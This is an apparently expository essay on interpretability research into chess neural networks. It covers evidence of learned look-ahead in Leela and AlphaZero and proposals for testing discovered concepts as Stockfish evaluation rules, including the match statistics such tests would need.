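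Go players may have gained more than chess players because they had no superhuman program to study with before AlphaGo. Chess engines had been stronger than any human since the early 2000s, so top chess players had already studied with them for more than a decade when AlphaZero appeared.

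## Calculation of future moves inside the network

In some of the puzzles that the grandmasters failed to solve, AlphaZero's move worked only because of a tactic later in the line. AlphaZero normally finds such tactics with MCTS, but its network may do part of the calculation in a single pass, before the search begins. Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation doesn't calculate future moves, which it leaves to the search. A network that does could therefore judge a position better, even if it measured the same quantities and gave them the same weights.

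### A mate threat in AlphaZero

The most direct evidence from AlphaZero itself comes from a probe for whether the opponent threatens mate in one. The probe's accuracy keeps rising throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network learned during training to look at least one move ahead. They think the loss function is a likely reason, because it trains the policy head to predict the result of a search.

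This evidence is weak because, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, a probe finds only a correlation, and a mate threat is also a fact about the current position. The network might detect it from familiar patterns, such as a queen and bishop aimed at the same square beside the king, without representing the mating move. Stronger evidence would locate a representation of a particular future move in the activations and show that altering it changes the network's current move.

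### A knight sacrifice in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such a move in Leela's 15-layer transformer, using only its policy head. They count in half-moves. The first is the move Leela must choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's follow-up.

In the main example, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. The sacrifice makes sense only to a player who has foreseen the rook's move, so a network that calculates future moves should have information about h4 when it picks the knight move.

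Jenner and colleagues looked for this information using activation patching. They made a second version of the position with a small change on h6, where a piece can block a rook on h4 from giving check further up the file. After this change, the knight move was no longer good. They ran the network on both positions, copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run, and let the original run continue. If the knight move then lost much of its probability, that square had held information the network needed.

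They measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability. In the early layers, the square that mattered most was h6, where the boards differed. In the middle layers it was h4, and in the late layers g6, from which the policy head reads the move.

The same pattern held on average over 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square where the third half-move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered one and the destinations of the first and third half-moves. That effect averaged 0.55, which would cut 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

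Jenner and colleagues next asked how information about h4 reaches g6. Each layer of this network has 24 attention heads, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that control how much information flows from one square to another. In the twelfth head of layer 12, the largest weight often connects the destination of the third half-move to that of the first. They set this one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, the correct move's log odds fell by more than 1.5, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

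Other heads seem to work out what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third half-move was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's destination square. In puzzles that continued beyond the third half-move, this blocking lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

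### Reading the third half-move with a probe

Finally, Jenner and colleagues tried to read the future move directly. A linear probe gives a score to one list of activations, but here they wanted to know whether two squares belong to the same plan. They used a bilinear probe, which gives each square *y* the score

*s*(*y*) = (*U***h**ᵧ) · (*V***h**₁)

where **h**ᵧ is the list of 768 activations on square *y* and **h**₁ the list on the square where the first half-move lands. The learned matrices *U* and *V* compress each list to 32 numbers, and the score is high when the two compressed lists point the same way. In the example, **h**₁ comes from g6, and the probe is right if h4 scores highest of all 64 squares.

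Using the network's activations after layer 12, the probe correctly predicted the destination of the third half-move in 92 per cent of test puzzles. Its accuracy was 15 per cent on a network with random parameters, so the probe couldn't have computed most of the answers by itself. A trained network that can't solve the puzzles would be a stricter baseline, because any trained network may encode which squares are tactically important without planning a move to them.

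The strongest results concern sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first half-move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. When the reply lands on a different square, most of the effects are weaker, and the single weight in layer 12 matters less than the other 4,095 combined.

Patching the square of the opponent's reply had little effect, which is also odd because real calculation has to allow for that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles are too obvious to matter, or that hiding the best reply from the network doesn't make the player's first move look any worse.

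### Longer and competing lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests on the same network to the fifth and seventh half-moves. Patching the destination square of the fifth half-move had a clear effect in many kinds of puzzle. The effect was small for the seventh, and a probe did only slightly better than one on a random network. Cruz describes this as looking up to seven moves ahead, but the count is in half-moves and includes the move Leela is about to play. The seventh half-move is the player's own fourth move, and it seems to be close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

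The effects depend on how the squares in a line repeat. They are strongest when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else, as in the knight sacrifice. They are weakest when the player captures the piece that has just moved, perhaps because a recapture takes little planning. The head from layer 12 responds to similar patterns whether they begin at the first, third or fifth half-move, with some exceptions. This suggests a general mechanism, though Cruz concedes that it could still be sophisticated pattern matching. Probes could also read the opponent's replies, so the network represents them, although patching doesn't show how it uses them.

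Jenner and colleagues had examined only one line at a time, and they use the word "search" only for comparing several. Cruz therefore looked for puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Only about 600 of some four million puzzles met all the conditions. Disturbing the follow-up in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other.

This shows that Leela can represent the follow-ups of two lines in the same pass. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them. Move probabilities must add up to 1, so if patching makes one move less attractive, the other gains probability automatically. The layer 12 head also seems to carry information within each line, with no sign of exchange between the lines.

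### Solutions that disappear before the output

Sandmann and colleagues asked what happens when Leela looks ahead and still plays the wrong move. They used the logit lens, a method first developed for language models, to find the move that Leela would choose at each layer. A logit is a move's raw score before the network converts the scores into probabilities. To read layer 8, for example, they zeroed out everything that later layers would add, kept the rescaling steps that the policy head needs, and passed the result through that head.

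The choices don't settle steadily on the final answer. In one puzzle Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and giving checkmate with a rook on h6, much as White did in the earlier example:

| Layer | Preferred move | Its probability | Probability of the knight sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Queen takes a pawn on b2 | 27.6% | 0.4% |
| 6 | Knight to g3 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 9 | Queen check on g1 | 49.0% | 19.0% |
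| 12 | Rook to h6 | 51.7% | 28.0% |
| 13 | Knight to g3 | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Final output | Knight to g3 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

In this puzzle the solution appears, disappears and returns, but in others it never returns. The revised version of the paper, which first appeared in August 2025, examines 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, chosen with Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficulty. For a puzzle to be included, Leela also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability of more than 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played, so it could follow the winning line when shown the start.

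The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The selection criteria favour sacrifices, so a comparison within an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles is fairer. In that set, 57 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of the puzzles Leela solves.

The preferred move changes across so many layers that one of them might favour the right move by chance. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests. A bilinear probe found the third half-move in up to 79 per cent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of solved ones, and patching and ablation gave similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects. So Leela represents the winning continuation in many of these puzzles.

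Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8's features to measure the later layers' preference for safer play. For a feature *c*, they calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change it on average:

Δ*c* = Σ π(*m*) × (*c* after move *m* − *c* now)

where π(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*. Suppose a sacrifice lowers a player's own king safety by 20 units and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the sacrifice 70 per cent and the quiet move 30 has a Δ*c* of −11. If the final output gives them 20 and 80 per cent, Δ*c* is +4. These numbers are invented, but they match the direction of the real shift. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king, while later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

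To test whether this caution causes the mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network by adding a fixed vector to its activations. The best setting, in layer 13, reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move. With it, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the ordinary set, the share solved rose from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. Leela solved 519 puzzles there that it had failed before, but failed 129 that it had solved. Adding random vectors helped much less.

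The 71.7 per cent probably exaggerates how many hidden solutions the steering recovered. The same setting also solved 34.4 per cent of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved. Together, the published percentages imply that these make up nearly half of the 519. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so steering towards them can find the answer even when the network had not found it earlier. Caution clearly contributes to the forgetting, but steering can't show that caution explains every recovered case.

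Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training target on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move. The training target therefore doesn't explain the forgetting, and the policy head would have learned the solutions if such positions had been common enough in training. The final layer's preference for cautious moves seems to help in ordinary play, since the full network is about 600 Elo stronger than the version that stops one layer earlier.

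Studying only Leela's moves therefore misses some of what the network has computed. But counting every good move from every layer would overestimate it, because the middle layers also produce many bad moves. The hidden mates in two aren't new chess knowledge, since Stockfish's search finds them easily.

### Weak and strong play in one network

Comparing strong play with weak play could show which calculations matter, but it usually means comparing two networks with different parameters. Even two stages of AlphaZero's training differ in almost every parameter. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, avoided this problem by using Maia-3, which takes a player's rating as an input and predicts how such a player would move. Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500 without changing any parameters.

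At each setting, Litman removed the network's 128 attention heads one at a time and measured how much the logit of a chosen move changed. The average depth of the computation is then

*D* = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

where the sums run over all the heads. Suppose only two heads matter, with effects of 0.6 in layer 2 and 0.2 in layer 5. The average depth is 2.2 / 0.8 = 2.75. If the later head's effect grows to 0.8, the average rises to 5.2 / 1.4 ≈ 3.7, although the early head does as much as before.

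Something like this happened in Maia-3. Between the lowest and highest ratings, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks that attack the king and queen, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The effect of an early head stayed roughly constant for all of these forks, while two deeper heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks.

Litman compares this with evidence that human players plan further ahead as they improve. But using deeper layers isn't the same as calculating more moves. After Litman subtracted the rise for the best other move in each position, the depth for mates in three rose no more clearly than the depth for mates in one. Even quiet moves and blunders came to depend on deeper layers. Maia-3 also learned from human games, so its strongest setting imitates a strong human and can't show what makes AlphaZero superhuman.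 Litman's study is therefore most useful for its method.

### Selected puzzles and altered activations

Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5 per cent of the 900,000 puzzles they started with. They chose puzzles in which Leela found every correct move by the player, but each of those moves was difficult for a much smaller network. They also chose altered boards that changed Leela's preference but barely affected the small network. This selection is reasonable for showing that look-ahead exists, and they didn't adjust the criteria to improve their results. But it can't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, which may need little calculation.

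Patching also mixes activations from two boards, which could put the network into an unnatural state. But the two boards in these experiments differ only slightly, and the low average for the other squares suggests that disruption alone rarely has a large effect. The bilinear probe supports the same conclusion without changing any activations. The concern is more serious for Sandmann and colleagues' steering, because the vector they added in layer 13 was half as long as the layer's average activations.

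### From Leela's transformer to AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network has no attention heads, so the connection in layer 12 has no direct counterpart there. Its convolutions also limit how quickly it could follow a line of play, because information can travel only two squares in a typical layer and needs about four layers to cross the board. Working out three long moves one after another would therefore take about 12 of the network's 20 layers, and seven would take about 28, more than it has. This limit is rough, because shorter moves would need fewer layers and the network could consider several moves in parallel. Even so, it makes the longest lines found in Leela a poor guide to how far ahead AlphaZero's network calculates.

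AlphaZero probably still does some look-ahead, because its policy head is trained on the same kind of target as Leela's. Activation patching and bilinear probes need only a separate list of activations for each square, which AlphaZero's layers provide. Outside researchers could try both methods on Leela's older convolutional networks. A similar result there would be much better evidence about AlphaZero.

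Researchers should also measure how patching affects the value head, since the patching experiments measured only the policy head. The two heads share the layers that contain the look-ahead, but the value head may not use it. If patching h4 in the knight example also lowered Leela's estimate of White's chances, the network would be using the coming checkmate to evaluate the position as well as to choose a move.

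## Writing a discovered concept as a rule and testing it in Stockfish

If AlphaZero's network contains a useful quantity that Stockfish 8 doesn't measure, adding that quantity to Stockfish 8 should make it play better. To test this, researchers would write a candidate quantity from the network as an explicit rule, add it to Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation, retune the weights and measure the change in strength. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a concept from AlphaZero or Leela. Training Stockfish's own neural network on Leela's evaluations is not such a test, because it produces no explicit rule.

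### Turning a concept into a weighted rule

The concept behind the bishop detour is a convenient example, because the queen sacrifice works only if Black's pawn has moved to h6. A first attempt at a rule might give White one point if Black's king is on g8 or h8, Black has a pawn on h6, and White has a pawn on g4 ready to attack it. Black would get a point under the mirrored conditions. If φ is White's points minus Black's, the evaluation becomes

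*v*′ = *v* + (*p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *k* · *b*) · φ

where *a* and *b* are the rule's weights in the middlegame and endgame, and *p* and *k* are the same blending factors as before. The source code of Stockfish (2022) contains dozens of such pairs. A bishop that controls the centre from a long diagonal, for example, earns 45 units in the middlegame and none in the endgame.

A tuning program can choose *a* and *b*. Peter Österlund, in *Texel's Tuning Method*, describes the approach he used for his engine Texel, which minimises

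*E* = (1/*N*) Σ (*R*ᵢ − 1/(1 + 10^(−*Kq*ᵢ/400)))²

Here *R*ᵢ is the result of the game that position *i* came from (0, ½ or 1), *q*ᵢ is the engine's score after a quiescence search, and *K* is a scaling constant. Österlund used about 8.8 million positions from 64,000 fast games to tune around 400 weights.

The developer of SlowChess, another engine, already tests new rules this way. According to 3DKingdoms' *Automatic Tuning & Learning for Slow Chess Blitz Classic*, he adds a term with zero weight, runs the tuner, and usually discards the term if the error barely falls. He dropped one rook term because it had become nearly the same as an existing one.

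A lower tuning error doesn't prove that a rule is good chess. Österlund's tuner penalised a white queen on b7 by 1.28 pawns, probably because a queen there has usually just taken a "poisoned" pawn. Tuning also made SlowChess favour knights on the edge of the board. Researchers can therefore use the tuning error for a quick first selection, but they still have to test whether the rule helps in games.

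### Letting a program write the rule

A person who writes the rule may misread the concept. Inductive logic programming offers an alternative. Researchers supply examples that the rule should cover, examples it should exclude, and a vocabulary of basic relations, and a program searches for a combination of relations that separates the two sets. A fork, for example, can be written as

fork(*P*, *from*, *to*) ← move(*from*, *to*, *P*, *P*′), attacks(*to*, *s*₁, *P*′), attacks(*to*, *s*₂, *P*′), *s*₁ ≠ *s*₂

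A move is a fork if, in the resulting position *P*′, the moved piece attacks enemy pieces on two different squares.

Chess has a long history in this field. *Inductive general game playing* (2019) cites Bain's work on rules for playing the ending of king and rook against king, and Morales's work on rules that describe forks. *Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019) covers a strategy, advancing a wall of pawns, but only in the simple case where every pawn reaches the last rank and nothing interferes.

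Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, turned seven of Morales's patterns into rules that suggest moves. They tested the rules on 325,830 positions from 5,000 online games. If *e*ᵢ is the difference in engine evaluation between the best move and a rule's *i*-th suggestion, the rule's divergence in one position is

Σ *e*ᵢ / log₂(1 + *i*)

with at most three suggestions. They averaged this over the positions where each rule applied, using Stockfish 14 as a strong judge and Maia-1100, a network that imitates beginners, as a weak one. Both engines looked only one half-move ahead.

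| Rule | Share of positions where it applies | Divergence from Stockfish 14 | Divergence from Maia-1100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten a piece | 96% | 379 | 9.2 |
| Give check | 45% | 549 | 4.0 |
| Fork king and another piece | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
| Discovered check | About 0% | 339 | 18.6 |
| Discovered threat | 96% | 376 | 1.2 |
| Skewer | 22% | 748 | 5.4 |
| Pin | 79% | 526 | 4.9 |
| Random legal move | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

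All seven rules did worse than random moves when evaluated with Stockfish, but five did better than random moves when evaluated with Maia. Krishnan and Martens conclude that the rules resemble a beginner's play.

The comparison with random moves may be unfair to the rules, though. The formula adds up the errors of all the suggested moves, so three moves with errors of 100 units each score 213, while one such move scores 100. The random baseline therefore had an advantage if it suggested only one move. It also covered every position, while the fork rule, for example, covered only positions where a fork was possible and where mistakes may be more serious.

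Krishnan and Martens propose, but don't run, a match between Maia-1100 and a copy that follows the rules. Whenever any rule applies, the copy would play the move suggested by the applicable rule with the lowest divergence from Stockfish. By their figures, the discovered-threat rule, which did worse than random, would choose about 96 per cent of the moves. The copy would probably lose badly, even if some of the other rules contain useful knowledge. Adding a rule to an evaluation as a weighted term avoids this problem because the tuner can give a weak rule little influence.

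Krishnan, Potts and colleagues later used a program to learn rules directly from 1,297 moves by beginners and tested the rules on 100 more (*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, 2026). Measured with Stockfish 14, the rules imitated the beginners better than random moves did. Researchers could run the same program on positions where AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 disagree, to find rules that cover AlphaZero's moves and exclude Stockfish's. But the program can only combine relations that people have defined for it, so it could miss a concept that needs a new relation.

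Language models can write more flexible rules. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had them write features as short Python functions, which a decision tree combined to evaluate chess positions. One version of the method finds the branch of the tree with the largest total error, shows the language model examples from that branch, and asks for a feature that distinguishes them. Applied to the remainder test, it could propose rules for the positions where Stockfish's features fail to predict AlphaZero's value. But one model needed up to 50,000 lines of code, which is too long to be a readable concept.

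### How many games the test needs

A single rule usually adds little to Stockfish's playing strength. *Elo Worth in King Danger* (FauziAkram, 2020) added estimates of how much each part of Stockfish's king danger formula is worth. The 2022 code lists twelve estimates, ranging from about half an Elo point to 24, with a median of 4.5. The most valuable part reduces the danger when the attacker has no queen. A gain of 5 Elo would therefore be a respectable result for a new rule.

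Such a gain raises the expected score from 0.5 to

1 / (1 + 10^(−5/400)) ≈ 0.5072

or by about 0.007. If 60 per cent of games are draws, close to the 59.5 per cent that Stockfish's *Useful data* reports for one large test, the other 40 per cent each differ from the average by half a point. The standard error after *n* games is then

√(0.4 × 0.25 / *n*) ≈ 0.316 / √*n*

and the gain equals two standard errors when *n* is about 7,700. But chance would push the measured gain below that line about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5 per cent level takes about twice as many games:

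| True gain | Change in expected score | Games until gain equals two standard errors | Games for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Elo | 0.0144 | 1,900 | 3,800 |
| 5 Elo | 0.0072 | 7,700 | 15,000 |
| 1 Elo | 0.0014 | 193,000 | 379,000 |
| 0.5 Elo | 0.0007 | 773,000 | 1,500,000 |

Playing each opening twice with colours reversed reduces these numbers. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the project's testing system analyses games in pairs, which saves a lot of computing. In the first test the developers ran when they removed the handcrafted evaluation, treating 100,000 games as independent would give a margin of about ±1.5 Elo. Next Chess Move reproduces a margin of ±1.1 Elo, which would take nearly twice as many games if they were treated as independent.

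The testing system also uses a sequential test, which compares two hypotheses as results arrive and stops once the evidence for one is strong enough. Stopping an ordinary match when the gain first reaches two standard errors would produce far too many false successes, because the score fluctuates by chance. Researchers would also need a fresh match to confirm any winner from a large batch of candidates, because two or three out of 100 useless rules would be expected to show a gain of two standard errors by luck.

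### Separating the rule from everything else that changed

Retuning alone can add far more than 5 Elo. Texel gained 99.6 Elo from Österlund's tuning, including 39.4 from changing which positions he used. Stockfish 8 had already been through years of tuning and would probably gain much less, but even a few points could be mistaken for the effect of the rule. The right opponent is therefore a Stockfish 8 without the rule, retuned equally thoroughly on the same positions. For the same precision, playing these two versions against each other takes a quarter as many games as playing each against the original and comparing the results.

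A meaningless rule may also improve Stockfish, because it gives the tuner another weight to adjust. Castled kings and pawns on h6 are more common at some stages of the game than others, so the example rule might gain Elo by correcting how Stockfish judges the stage of the game. Researchers should write perhaps 20 random rules with as many conditions as the real one, each applying in about as many positions, and tune them the same way. If several random rules reduce the error as much as the real one, the real rule's success is only weak evidence about AlphaZero's concept.

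A rule also takes time to compute. Stockfish's *Useful data* estimates that a 1 per cent change in speed is worth 2.1 Elo in games with ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, and 1.4 Elo in games with six times as much time. A rule that slowed the engine by 2 per cent would lose about 4 Elo in the faster games, nearly cancelling a gain of 5 Elo. Researchers can remove the effect of speed by letting both versions search the same number of positions per move. But a rule that itself searched several moves ahead would then look like excellent positional knowledge, so they should also report results for equal time.

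Stockfish's search settings may also need retuning. A post in the forum thread *Stockfish classical going downhill now* (2020) argues that a better evaluation lets the engine safely discard more moves than it could with the handcrafted one. An improved evaluation could therefore add less playing strength than it should while the search is still tuned for the old one. If the researchers retune the search for one version, they have to retune it for the other.

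A rule that passes all these controls might still be just a new weighting of features Stockfish already has. The simplest check is to train a flexible model to predict φ from Stockfish 8's feature values, then use its prediction in place of the rule. If the engine improves just as much, the rule only combined quantities that Stockfish already had.

### A network with nothing new to find

Researchers also need to test the whole method on a case where they know the answer. They could train a network with AlphaZero's architecture only to predict Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation. They would then repeat every step on this network, from the probes of McGrath and colleagues to the search for unnamed features and the writing of rules. Since the network learned only from Stockfish's features, they should find nothing new.

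Any discoveries the method reports in the imitation network are false, and their number is a baseline for AlphaZero. If 18 of 1,000 candidates from AlphaZero pass every filter and 15 of 1,000 from the imitation network do too, most of AlphaZero's 18 are probably also false discoveries. Some false discoveries are predictable. For example, the imitation network might count the pieces attacking a king as a step in calculating the king safety score, and a method that compares this count only with Stockfish's totals could mistake it for a new quantity.

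Training the value head is easy, because Stockfish 8 can label millions of positions quickly. The policy head is harder, since the handcrafted evaluation doesn't give move probabilities. Researchers could evaluate the position after each legal move and convert those scores into probabilities, which adds only one half-move of calculation. If they trained the policy head on the results of a deep search instead, the network might learn look-ahead, and the control would no longer have a known answer.

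Stockfish's first learned evaluation isn't a clean control for the same reason. Its training scores came from searches by the handcrafted version, according to Towards Data Science's *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2*. A second imitation network trained on such scores would still be useful, because a candidate concept that appears in it but not in the first imitation network is probably something Stockfish obtains by calculation.

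Researchers should also test whether the method can find a concept they know is missing. They could delete the passed pawns term from Stockfish 8 and from their list of features, then look for new concepts in AlphaZero. The method should rediscover passed pawns, and adding the resulting rule to Stockfish should recover much of the lost strength. If it doesn't, a failure to find other concepts would be very weak evidence that AlphaZero knows nothing beyond Stockfish's features.

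### What a failed test would mean

A rule can fail to make Stockfish much stronger even when the knowledge behind it is correct. In Stockfish's own tests, tablebases that give the correct result for every ending with up to six pieces added only 15.8 Elo to Stockfish 8 in fast games. Most games are decided before such endings arise, or the search already handles them well enough.

Rare concepts have the same problem. If a rule matters in 2 per cent of games and raises the score in those games by 0.05, the average gain is 0.001. Researchers would need about 400,000 games for that gain to equal two standard errors, or about 160 if every game started from a position where the rule matters. They would have to choose those positions before seeing how either version plays them.

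The network's knowledge may also be too distributed to fit in a short rule. By 2023, the handcrafted evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the learned one, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, and that gap could consist of thousands of adjustments, each too small to detect in a match. Researchers could check whether the translation into a rule is at fault by adding the concept's score, **v** · **z**, directly to Stockfish's evaluation instead. This would be very slow, so Stockfish would have to search the same number of positions with and without the score. Researchers would also first need to remove any part of the score that merely tracks AlphaZero's expected result, or Stockfish would improve by using AlphaZero's overall evaluation. If the remaining score helps and the written rule doesn't, the rule fails to capture the concept.

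Stockfish's search may already supply the information the rule adds. If so, the rule should help when the engine searches a thousand positions per move but not when it searches a million. If the concept is only a different weighting of familiar features, the retuned control may gain as much as the version with the rule, but only if that weighting is fixed. The tuner can change how much king safety counts overall, but it can't make king safety count for more when the centre is open.
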